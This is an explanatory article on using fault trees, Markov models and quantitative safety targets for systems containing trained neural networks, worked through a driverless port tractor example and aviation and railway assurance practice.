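# Fault trees and Markov models for systems that contain machine-learning components

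## How fault trees and Markov models calculate the risk of a system

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how failures of a system's parts can cause the whole system to fail, with rules for calculating the probability of system failure from the probabilities of the part failures. A Markov model is used to calculate similar probabilities for systems whose condition changes over time. Safety engineers use both to estimate how often an aircraft, a power station or a train will do something dangerous, and they compare the estimate with a limit set by a regulator or a standard. They developed these methods for parts that break, such as relays, valves and pumps. Some systems now also contain parts such as neural networks that detect obstacles in camera images, and how to include these in the calculation is far from obvious.

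Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of more than 150 papers. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back, found it unacceptably low, and gave up quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to such analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) lists the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies that now require fault trees. This slightly overstates the FAA's position, because its guidance on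 the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), presents fault trees as one of several acceptable methods.

### From the top event down to the basic events

The analyst builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with the top event, which is the hazardous system failure whose probability they want to calculate. They then work out what could directly cause it, what could cause each of those causes, and so on, until they reach basic events, which are failures they can assign a probability to without breaking them down further. Gates connect the levels and specify how lower-level failures combine to cause a higher-level one.

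The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs. If the inputs have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and are independent, it stays quiet only when every input stays quiet, so

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

An AND gate needs all of its inputs, which gives a plain product:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In a small example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, three events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 feed an AND gate, so its output has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012. That output and a fourth event, with probability 0.1, feed an OR gate, so the top event has probability 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108.

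Between these two lies the K-of-M gate, which needs at least K of its M inputs. When all the inputs are independent and share one probability p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and

P(K-of-M) = Σ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i), summed from i = K to i = M,

where C(M, i) is the number of ways of choosing i inputs out of M. Three memory units that each fail with probability 0.1, in a computer that can spare only one of them, give a 2-of-3 gate: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. One has to watch which way the gate counts. A system that needs K working parts out of M fails once M − K + 1 of them have failed, so a requirement for 6 successes in 12 attempts turns into a 7-of-12 gate for failures. The same gate can also describe a single part that makes repeated attempts, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses it in this way for a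 detector that looks at a series of images of the same sign.

### A small tree with numbers

Take a driverless tractor that moves containers around a port, and suppose that it has two ways of noticing an obstacle. One is a camera with a neural network. The other is a radar with conventional signal processing. Either can apply the brakes alone, and both draw their current from one power supply. The top event is that the tractor does not brake for an obstacle in its path. The probabilities here are invented, and each applies to one demand, that is, one occasion on which an obstacle is really there:

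- C, the camera channel misses the obstacle: 0.01
- R, the radar channel misses it: 0.001
- S, the power supply is dead at that moment: 0.0001

The top gate is an AND gate, since both channels have to fail. Under it stand two OR gates, one for each channel, because a channel fails either through its own fault or through loss of power. Written as logic, the top event is (C or S) and (R or S). Multiplied out and simplified, this becomes

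S or (C and R).

The two terms correspond to the tree's minimal cut sets, {S} and {C, R}, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The combination {S, C} also causes the top event, but it is not minimal because S is enough by itself. Minimal cut sets are useful even before any probabilities are assigned, because a set with one member identifies a part whose failure alone causes the top event. The FAA's rules do not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and the FAA treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

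The exact probability follows by taking the supply first. With probability 0.0001 it is dead and the tractor certainly fails to brake. With probability 0.9999 it is alive, and then both channels have to miss: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. Together,

P(top) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

Software for large fault trees commonly works in a similar way. It fixes one event after another as "occurred" or "did not occur" and stores the results in a structure called a binary decision diagram.

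The rare-event approximation is quicker and adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. For the tractor it gives 0.0001 + 0.00001, the same figure to four digits. It double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, so it can only overestimate the probability, and the error is small as long as failures are rare. For the three memory units above, it gives 0.03 instead of 0.028. It becomes inaccurate when failures are common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with probability 0.1 each, for which the sum is 1 and the true value is 0.65.

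A worse mistake is to calculate the tree gate by gate and forget that S appears in it twice. The camera's OR gate has probability 0.010099 and the radar's has 0.0010999, and their product is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the right answer. The product formula assumes independence, which means that the failure of one input must not change the probability that the others fail. Here, if the camera channel is down, the supply is more likely to be dead, and so the radar channel is more likely to be down too. The figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would be correct for a tractor with a separate supply for each channel. Adding a second supply would therefore lower the original tractor's risk tenfold, whereas a perfect camera would lower it by only 9 per cent.

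The product 0.01 × 0.001 also assumes independence, which holds only if the camera and the radar do not tend to miss the same obstacles. If they do, a fault tree with correct logic can still greatly underestimate the risk. Common-cause analysis addresses this problem.

### States, rates and repair

The figure of 0.0001 for the power supply comes from its failure rate and its running time. Manufacturers describe parts that break at random by a failure rate, written λ (lambda), in failures per hour. If λ is constant and nobody repairs the part, the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Suppose that the supply fails once in 100,000 hours on average, so that λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability that it has failed is then about 0.0001 after ten hours and 0.095 after 10,000 hours. The right figure depends on how long a failed supply goes unrepaired.

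A Markov model takes this into account by describing the system as a set of states with rates of moving between them, on the assumption that the next move depends only on the present state and not on how the system got there. The supply needs only two states, working (W) and failed (F). It moves from W to F at the failure rate λ and back at the repair rate μ. If someone takes ten hours on average to notice and replace a dead supply, while the tractor keeps driving, then μ = 0.1 per hour.

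Let p_W and p_F be the probabilities of the two states at time t. Probability flows into F at the rate λp_W and out of it at the rate μp_F, so the balance equation is

dp_F/dt = λp_W − μp_F, with p_W + p_F = 1.

For a supply that starts in working order the solution is

p_F(t) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)).

When μ = 0, this reduces to the formula for a part without repair. Otherwise the exponential term decays to almost nothing, here within a few tens of hours, and the flows in and out become equal. The long-run probability that the supply is dead is then λ/(λ + μ) = 0.00001/0.10001, or almost exactly 0.0001, which is the number in the tree.

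The same model also gives the frequency of failures, λp_W, which is close to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Ruijters and Stoelinga observe that if a failure of railway points derails a train, the fact that it happened matters much more than how long the points were out of order afterwards. But for the tractor's supply the duration matters, because harm follows only if an obstacle appears while the supply is dead.

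So far the Markov model has only supplied a number for a tree, and that is enough as long as technicians repair every part independently of the others. But if two identical parts share one technician, the second part to fail has to wait, and the long-run probability that both are down at once is about twice what an AND gate gives. The analyst can account for this in a Markov model just by entering the correct repair rate for the state "both down".

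A static fault tree also ignores the order in which components fail. For example, a switch may bring a spare unit into service when the main unit fails. A switch failure is then harmful only if it happens before the main unit fails, because the spare can't take over. An AND gate over "main unit fails" and "switch fails" counts both sequences. With constant failure rates, no repair and a short mission, the harmful sequence accounts for only half of the gate's probability. A Markov model distinguishes the two sequences because they pass through different states.

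Failures that stay hidden for a while require a third state. Suppose the tractor has a self-test that finds a dead supply after one hour on average, and the tractor then stops and waits nine hours for a new one. The supply is still out of action for ten hours each time, but only the first hour is dangerous. The long-run probability that the supply is dead and nobody knows is about λ divided by the discovery rate, or 10⁻⁵, and the probability that the tractor fails to brake drops from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst can also model the surroundings by adding a clear state and a foggy one, with rates at which fog arrives and lifts, and a different probability of a miss in each.

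Markov models can become very large. A system of n parts that each either work or do not work has 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for twenty parts. The FAA therefore recommends Markov analysis for cases that are hard to handle in a fault tree. The dynamic fault tree is a middle option that adds gates for sequences and spares, and the handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues includes a method for converting such a tree into a Markov model. The model above also assumes constant rates, so a ten-year-old supply is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This assumption is convenient, but it is false for anything that wears out.

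### What counts as safe enough

A calculated probability means little until one has something to compare it with. That something is a quantitative safety target, the highest acceptable average probability of a hazardous failure, and it tightens as the consequences get worse. For large aeroplanes the FAA's upper limits are these:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
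|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, rests partly on a guess and a simplifying assumption. In the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was preparing to certify Concorde, it put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. To avoid adding up every hazard, the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has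 kept the numbers because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe. It cautions that they are not accident-rate goals, that data on component failures are rarely precise, and that meeting 10⁻⁹ on paper is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

European railway standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The hazard rate of a SIL 3 function, which is the expected number of hazardous failures per hour of operation, must be below 10⁻⁷.

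The tractor's 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ cannot be compared directly with such a limit, because it is a probability per demand and the limit is a rate per hour. Multiplying it by the number of demands per hour gives an hourly rate. In a yard where an obstacle appears once in 100 hours, the tractor fails to brake 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is eleven times the SIL 3 limit. In a yard where an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, the same tractor fails 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour and meets the limit.

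Averaging over hours can also make a system look safer than it is if the system matters for only a few minutes. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, dividing its probability by the length of an eight-hour flight would make it look eight times safer. The FAA prevents this by applying the limit to each flight, whatever its length, when a failure is tied to one phase of flight.

### Parts that break and parts that were wrong from the start

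Everything in the tractor's tree had a probability, but engineers do not give one to every cause of failure. Random hardware failures are physical breakdowns at unpredictable times, and a failure rate describes them well. Development errors are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, and are present from the first day. For these, aviation relies instead on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes, such as reviews and tests. According to the FAA, engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many states for that, so they control errors through the rigour of the development process. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigour is required, in grades called development assurance levels.

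Software failures are all of the second kind. A program does not wear out, and Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, notes that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid any notion of its failure probability. By convention, then, a fault tree for an aircraft includes breakdowns of the computer but not mistakes in the code that runs on it. Pai explains why a trained model does not fit this convention. The part of the system that matters here may be called a learned component, which consists of one or more trained models and the hardware, software and pre- and post-processing needed to run them. A model that has stopped learning gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so its wrong outputs are not random breakdowns. But they need not come from a mistake that a reviewer could find and correct, either. Even if the code has no faults and the training went as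 planned, the model can be wrong about some inputs because it has not generalised to them from its training examples. Such a wrong output is called a performance insufficiency.

Developers also expect some such errors and measure how often they occur on test data, and the resulting rate looks much like a failure probability. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for the learned component. He enters its wrong outputs in a fault tree as a basic event, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. The 0.01 for the tractor's camera was the same kind of entry. The figure for the power supply came from a failure rate and a repair time, but the camera can miss an obstacle even when nothing in it or its network has broken.

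## What a failure probability means for a trained model

A failure probability like the 0.01 for the tractor's camera can come from the mix of obstacles that the tractor meets. Suppose that 70 per cent of these obstacles are parked vehicles, 25 per cent are people on their feet, 4 per cent are stray pallets and 1 per cent are people lying on the ground. The network always detects the first three kinds and never detects a person on the ground. An engineer could write down its answer to each kind in advance, but its failure probability is still 0.01 because it misses 1 per cent of the obstacles that the tractor meets.

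### A sum over inputs

In general, the failure probability of a trained model is

p = Σ P(x) × w(x), summed over all inputs x,

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pai describes p as the share of wrong outputs in an endless sequence of inputs that arrive with the probabilities P(x). For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

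Software engineers call P the operational profile. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) equates p with the probability of failure on demand, a measure from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls p the "probability of misclassification per random input".

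The failure probability depends on the model only through w, and it also depends on the port through P. If the port opens a repair yard where mechanics lie under vehicles, and people on the ground come to make up 5 per cent of the obstacles, the failure probability rises to 0.05 without any change to the network.

Machine-learning researchers know the same quantity as the generalisation error. They define it as the expected value of a loss function, which scores each output against the correct one, over the joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y. The zero-one loss gives a wrong output a score of 1 and a right one a score of 0. Pai proves that, for a model that chooses between two answers, the generalisation error R under this loss is exactly the failure probability:

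R = Σₓ Σᵧ w(x) P(x, y) = Σₓ w(x) Σᵧ P(x, y) = Σₓ w(x) P(x) = p.

The proof works because summing P(x, y) over all values of y gives P(x). It would also work for more than two answers, but it needs the zero-one loss. Developers usually train networks on other loss functions, and a low average loss on one of those is not a failure probability. If every image contains the object in question, p is the false negative rate, which developers routinely estimate.

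The analyst still has to decide which outputs count as wrong. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague because it doesn't specify what makes something a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, or how much of the person may be hidden. In a fault tree, only errors that can lead to the top event matter.

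The choice of inputs matters just as much. Suppose an obstacle is visible in 1 per cent of camera frames. A network that never reports an obstacle is wrong about only 1 per cent of frames, but it misses every obstacle. For the basic event "the camera misses the obstacle", P therefore has to be the profile of inputs that contain an obstacle. The probability of a false alarm is a separate sum over the inputs that contain none.

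### From a fixed model to a long-run frequency

The case for giving a trained model a failure probability runs like this:

1. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input.
2. Inputs arrive at random, in the proportions of the operational profile.
3. Wrong outputs therefore also arrive at random, and in the long run their share is p.
4. The operational profile stays the same for as long as anyone relies on p.

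Determinism is the least troublesome of these assumptions. A feedforward network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input. The learned component around it may well have memory, because post-processing often combines several images before raising an alarm, but the analyst can treat the whole sequence of images as one input. The argument would also work without determinism if w(x) were a probability between 0 and 1 rather than either 0 or 1. A model that keeps learning in service is a harder case because w itself changes, and both Pai and Zhao et al. restrict their methods to fixed models.

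Errors can be random without being independent. Consecutive camera frames look much alike, and Pai accepts that the images reaching his sign detector are correlated. The expected number of wrong frames in n frames is still np, but the wrong frames tend to come in runs. When the tractor meets a person on the ground, its network misses them in frame after frame, so the probability of two misses in a row is far higher than p². This is a problem for any component that, like the sign detector, bases its decision on several images.

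The definition also assumes that every input has one correct output. Zhao and colleagues mention images that different people label differently, and they call the error that remains even for the best conceivable classifier the Bayes error. For example, identical images of a dark, blurred shape might show a person in 30 per cent of cases and a tarpaulin in the rest. A network that answers "no person" is then wrong on 30 per cent of these images, and one that answers "person" is wrong on 70 per cent. Pai's proof excludes this case when it moves w(x) outside the sum over y, because that step assumes that x determines the correct output. The definition still works if w(x) becomes the probability that the network's answer is wrong, here 0.3 or 0.7.

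These errors belong in the fault tree because the tractor can hit the person even when the mistake is excusable. But some disagreements between labellers are about what a word means. If one labeller counts a driver in a parked car as a pedestrian and another does not, the engineers have to decide which definition the requirement uses before anyone can calculate a failure probability.

Inputs from outside the operating domain, the conditions in which the component is meant to work, need separate treatment. Burton makes the acceptance condition a conditional probability, so only inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the domain count towards it. That is reasonable as a specification, but the other inputs will still arrive. If a fraction q of all demands falls outside the domain, the overall figure is

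p = (1 − q) × p_in + q × p_out,

where p_in and p_out are the failure probabilities inside and outside. Suppose that p_in is 10⁻⁴, that one demand in a thousand comes during a snowfall for which nobody designed the component, and that it then fails half the time. The overall failure probability is 6 × 10⁻⁴, and snow accounts for five sixths of it. An analyst who enters only p_in in the tree needs another basic event for operation outside the domain. Pai would give the pre-processing, or the system as a whole, the job of keeping such inputs away from the model. He would also include abnormal and extreme inputs in the description of the domain, instead of treating them as a separate problem of robustness.

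The assumption that the operational profile stays the same is the weakest part of the argument because it concerns the world outside the component. Pai concedes that the failure probability may change as the inputs do, and limits it to the period over which engineers expect the input distribution to be stable. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the profile a major challenge for every safety argument that relies on field experience. Burton is more pessimistic, writing that nobody can ever perfectly characterise the input distribution for systems as complex as automated driving, so any stated failure rate only approximates the one that users will experience.

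### The older dispute about software

Engineers had much the same argument about ordinary programs long before neural networks. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue that a numerical reliability target is as appropriate for software as for hardware. They agree that a program that has failed on some input will always fail on it until somebody removes the fault. In their view, the word "systematic" correctly describes this mechanism, but people wrongly extend it to the failures that users experience over time. The timing of those failures is uncertain because nobody can predict every future input or know which untried inputs would make the program fail.

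By contrast, aviation's software guideline, DO-178C, states that developing software to a given level of rigour does not imply a failure rate (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). It also rejects the methods then available for predicting reliability from development data, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes the underlying gap between failure, which concerns how software behaves when it runs, and most assurance work, which consists of examining documents such as requirements and specifications.

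Daniels and Tudor object above all to treating software execution as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with the same probability of success each time. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on each run and gives a wrong output when the counter returns to zero. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program can't handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They also cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because a small change in the operational profile from Ariane 4 made the software fail.

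The programs in these examples still have a long-run failure frequency. The counter program fails once in 65,536 runs if it recovers after each failure, and the calendar program fails on one day in 1,461. But when failures come at fixed points in a cycle, a clean record can reveal little about that frequency. Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the examples break the conditions that any Bernoulli process has to meet. Littlewood and Strigini also took issue with the article in a letter to the journal, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin's point is mathematically correct, but it offers an engineer limited reassurance, because checking the conditions requires knowing about the counter. Daniels and Tudor's more persuasive complaint is that it is very hard to identify everything in the environment that a program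 depends on.

Supporters of probabilities also accept some limits. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, posted to a system safety mailing list, Jensen (2015) drew on decades of work with military systems to question the claim that probability is the only candidate for a calculus of uncertainty. Littlewood conceded in reply that the processes Jensen described did not look suitable for simple Bernoulli or Poisson models.

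The case for assigning a failure probability is stronger for trained models than for conventional software. Daniels and Tudor suggest that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0, since the program is either correct or not. A team writing a small control program can reasonably aim for no faults, but a team training a network on camera images has no list of faults to work through. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that failure probabilities are controversial for conventional software but still consider them useful for machine learning. The objection about the environment applies in full to trained models, and may be stronger, because a network can depend on features of its surroundings that no designer chose.

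The usual practice under IEC 61508 is to keep software errors to an acceptable level through the development process and to set a numerical budget for random failures. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) regard many learned models as statistical models, and conclude that the models' errors should use up part of the budget for random failures. They work at the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland.

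They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to one measured number. It answers "right" whenever the number exceeds a threshold z. If the numbers for left-hand objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of wrongly calling such an object "right" is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The classifier has to learn m and σ from a sample, so the calculation uses pessimistic bounds for both. Each bound has a probability γ of being wrong, and the total to set against the budget is α + 2γ. At SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, the limit is 0.1 failures per demand. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's share into α = 0.025 and 2γ = 0.025. Half of it thus pays for not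 knowing the two parameters exactly.

They call the example academic because it assumes that the data are normally distributed. As a research challenge, they pose an only slightly harder problem, in which points in a plane belong to two classes and their distribution is unknown. They write that if nobody can give a safety argument for this problem under assumptions that can be checked in practice, at least some classes of algorithm are unusable for safety. The challenge has only two dimensions, while a camera image has thousands or millions.

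### Frames, demands and hours

A failure probability is meaningless without its unit. Developers of a detection network usually count errors per frame. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, 10 frames a second and an obstacle constantly in view, the network misses the obstacle in 360 of the 36,000 frames in an hour. The number of hazards this creates depends on how the misses are spread over time. If they are scattered, each one delays detection by a tenth of a second and the tractor still brakes in time. If they come in one unbroken run, the network misses an obstacle for 36 seconds, and the tractor may hit it. The rate per frame is the same in both cases, and Burton therefore lists a maximum number of successive errors as a possible requirement alongside the average failure rate.

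A fault tree for a system that has to react to something needs the failure probability per demand, and for the tractor a demand is a whole encounter with an obstacle. The component fails on the demand if it does not respond in time, however many frames it classified correctly. As in the tractor's two yards, the hourly figure is then

hazard rate = demand rate × failure probability per demand,

provided that every failure on a demand is hazardous and nothing else steps in to prevent the harm.

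Reliability requirements in different units can look further apart than they are. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives two examples. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to achieve 10⁻³ failures per demand, and aircraft flight control may have to achieve 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, 10⁻³ failures per demand would equal about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The aircraft requirement would then be about 100 times stricter, although the two original numbers differ by a factor of a million.

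IEC 61508 has separate limits for systems that act only on rare demands and for systems in frequent or continuous use, as a table reproduced by Daniels and Tudor shows:

| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
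| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

In every row the figure per demand is 10,000 times the figure per hour, so the two columns agree for a system that faces one demand in 10,000 hours, or roughly every fourteen months. An obstacle detector on a vehicle faces demands much more often. Suppose it meets an obstacle every ten hours and fails on 5 × 10⁻⁴ of its demands. That failure probability would fall within SIL 3 in the column for rare demands, but the hazard rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

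Targets need the same conversion in reverse. In Pai's example of an aircraft braking alert, the target for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so he halves the target to 2 × 10⁻⁴, in effect the limit for each sign.

### Who faces the average

Suppose that a detector misses an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴ by day and 10⁻² by night, and that 9 per cent of demands come at night. Its failure probability is

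0.91 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.09 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³ per demand.

The manufacturer can quote 10⁻³ in good faith, and the detector meets a target of 10⁻³ if the target applies to the average. But an operator who works only at night faces a failure probability of 10⁻², ten times the quoted figure, and one who works only by day faces 10⁻⁴, a tenth of it. Night-time demands account for 91 per cent of the failures. If they double from 9 to 18 per cent of all demands, perhaps because a port adds a late shift, the average rises to 1.9 × 10⁻³, even though the detector performs no worse in either condition.

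Littlewood wrote of conventional software that a product's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. He added that no method then existed for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

For the detector there is a partial way round this. If the manufacturer states the day and night figures separately, each operator can weight them by their own share of night-time demands, s:

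p = (1 − s) × 10⁻⁴ + s × 10⁻².

The hazard rate is likewise the sum, over all conditions, of the demand rate multiplied by the failure probability in each condition. This corrects only for differences that were measured separately. The night failure probability, for example, is an average over floodlit yards and unlit quays in both dry and wet weather. An operator with an unlit quay may face a failure probability well above 10⁻², but cannot learn this from the formula.

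## Development errors: which are counted and which are left to process

The miss probability that an analyst enters for the tractor's camera can include misses caused by a broken part, a network that did not generalise to the obstacle, or a mistake made while building the system. Aviation engineers assign probabilities to breakdowns but control development errors through the rigour of the development process. This division is hard to maintain for a learned component, because a test that measures its ordinary misses also detects some development errors and cannot reveal others.

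### Four hard cases

A development error in a learned component can lie in the data or the training as well as in the requirements, design or implementation. Unlike a random hardware failure, it is present in every copy of the product on the day of delivery. A worn memory chip that corrupts one of the network's stored weights causes one tractor to start missing people at an unpredictable time. If an engineer loads the wrong weights file, the whole fleet misses the same people from the first day, and replacing a camera does not help.

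Development errors are harder to distinguish from performance insufficiencies. A workable test is to classify a problem as a development error if somebody did something that a competent reviewer could have recognised as wrong, and as a performance insufficiency otherwise.

Suppose staff follow labelling instructions that class people sitting on the ground as cargo. The network learns this rule and generalises it very well, so the tractor does not respond to anyone sitting on the ground. This is a development error in the data. If the same staff labelled the test images, the test counts every such miss as a correct answer.

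Scattered labelling slips have the opposite effect. If a network that chooses between two answers is wrong with probability e, and a fraction ε of the test labels is wrong for unrelated reasons, the measured error rate is

e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε.

With e = 0.001 and ε = 0.01 this comes to 0.011, so the network appears to fail eleven times as often as it does. Random mistakes cause this overestimate, whereas consistent mistakes hide real failures.

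How to classify a weather condition that is missing from the data depends on the operating domain. If the domain includes fog and the team collected no images of it, the team made a development error in the data, although the resulting misses look like performance insufficiencies. If the domain excludes fog but the port has fog every autumn, the mistake is in the requirements. If the domain excludes fog and the port has committed to stopping its tractors when fog arrives, the component contains no error, and the fault tree should instead include the event that a tractor drives in fog anyway.

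Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, sorts such cases differently, by the kind of uncertainty they cause. In its terms, uncertainty is epistemic when the training data do not cover the whole operating domain or the description of the domain is incomplete, and adding suitable data reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data themselves, from sensor noise, collection errors or noisy labels, and some of it always remains. EASA leaves epistemic uncertainty to the development process and wants the safety calculation to include aleatory uncertainty. The development process would therefore deal with the missing fog, while label noise would enter the calculation. The people labelled as cargo fit neither category well, since a wrong instruction is not random and correcting it removes the error completely.

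Faults can also arise when engineers convert the model for its target chip. Developers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it to run on a small one, often by replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. They expect the rounding to change a few outputs, and the lost accuracy is part of the component's performance. But if the conversion software mishandles one layer and cuts off all values above some limit, the chip runs a different network from the one the team approved. This is an ordinary implementation error, and tests of the original network cannot find it.

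The last case is a wrong requirement. Suppose engineers ask for detection of every obstacle taller than 40 centimetres. A person lying on the ground is shorter than that, so the team can train and test the network exactly as required, the network can pass, and the tractor can still run over the person. Nobody who works only on the learned component is likely to notice the mistake, because finding it requires comparing the requirement with what happens in the port.

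### How aviation assigns assurance levels

An aircraft's fault tree conventionally leaves out software errors, so the failure probability for a digital function covers only the reliability of its inputs and of the computer that runs it. According to EASA, engineers treat software errors as a possible common cause of several failures and guard against them through system architecture and development assurance.

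The industry guidelines ARP4754B, for aircraft system development, and ARP4761A, for safety assessment, set out the procedure. Each function, and each item of hardware or software that implements it, receives a development assurance level from A to E. Level A applies if an error could by itself have a catastrophic effect, B if the effect could be hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if an error would have no effect on safety.

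Several functions may have to go wrong together before anything dangerous happens, and then some of them may qualify for a lower level. The analyst finds these combinations with functional failure sets. A functional failure set is a group of functions or items whose development errors would together cause the top event. It corresponds to a minimal cut set, except that its members contain mistakes instead of breaking down. The assignment goes as follows:

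1. Classify the severity of the top event.
2. List the functional failure sets, usually from the minimal cut sets of a fault tree.
3. If a set has only one member, give that member the full level for the severity.
4. If a set has several members, check whether they are independent. Functional independence means that the functions differ enough to make a shared mistake in their requirements unlikely. Item development independence means the same for mistakes in design and code.
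5. If they are independent, choose one of the combinations in the table below.
6. If a member belongs to several sets, give it the strictest level that any of them demands.

| Severity of the top event | Set with one member | One member keeps the full level | Two members share the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A for one, at least C for the others | B for two, at least C for any others |
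| Hazardous | B | B for one, at least D for the others | C for two, at least D for any others |
| Major | C | C for one, the others according to their own effects | D for two, any others according to their own effects |

Each member must have at least the level that its own errors would require if they occurred alone. A designer also can't keep lowering levels by dividing the functions more finely, because each set for a catastrophic top event must still contain one member at level A or two at level B.

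The port tractor's top event is classed as hazardous because it could kill one or two people. The minimal cut sets were {S}, for the power supply, and {C, R}, for the camera and the radar. If the power supply has a small control program, that program forms a set of its own and needs level B. The camera and the radar may both be developed to level C, or the radar to level B and the camera to level D. If false alarms from the camera make the tractor brake so hard that it can shed its container, and the analyst classes this as major, the camera needs at least level C whatever the radar's level.

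Both reductions depend on independence, which is questionable here. Different teams may have built the two channels on different hardware, but if both worked from the requirement about 40 centimetres, both channels ignore a person on the ground. The items can then still have lower levels, but the work on the common requirements has to meet the full level B. If two different functions run on the same software, the software keeps the full level.

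None of these rules contains a probability. A failure of major severity has both Level C and a numerical limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but Level C does not stand for that failure rate. Pai likewise says that assurance levels and numerical targets address different concerns and are linked only by the severity of the failure.

### Three treatments of a learned component

Suppose, more kindly than usual, that somebody knows every cause of the camera's misses. It fails on 10 of every 1,000 demands, as before, and the misses divide up like this:

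| Cause of the miss | Misses per 1,000 demands | Visible when testing the trained network | Visible when testing on the tractor's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong about a properly labelled obstacle | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Fault in the conversion for the chip | 1 | No | Yes |
| Class mislabelled in training and test data | 2 | No | No |
| Obstacle below the required height | 1 | No | No |

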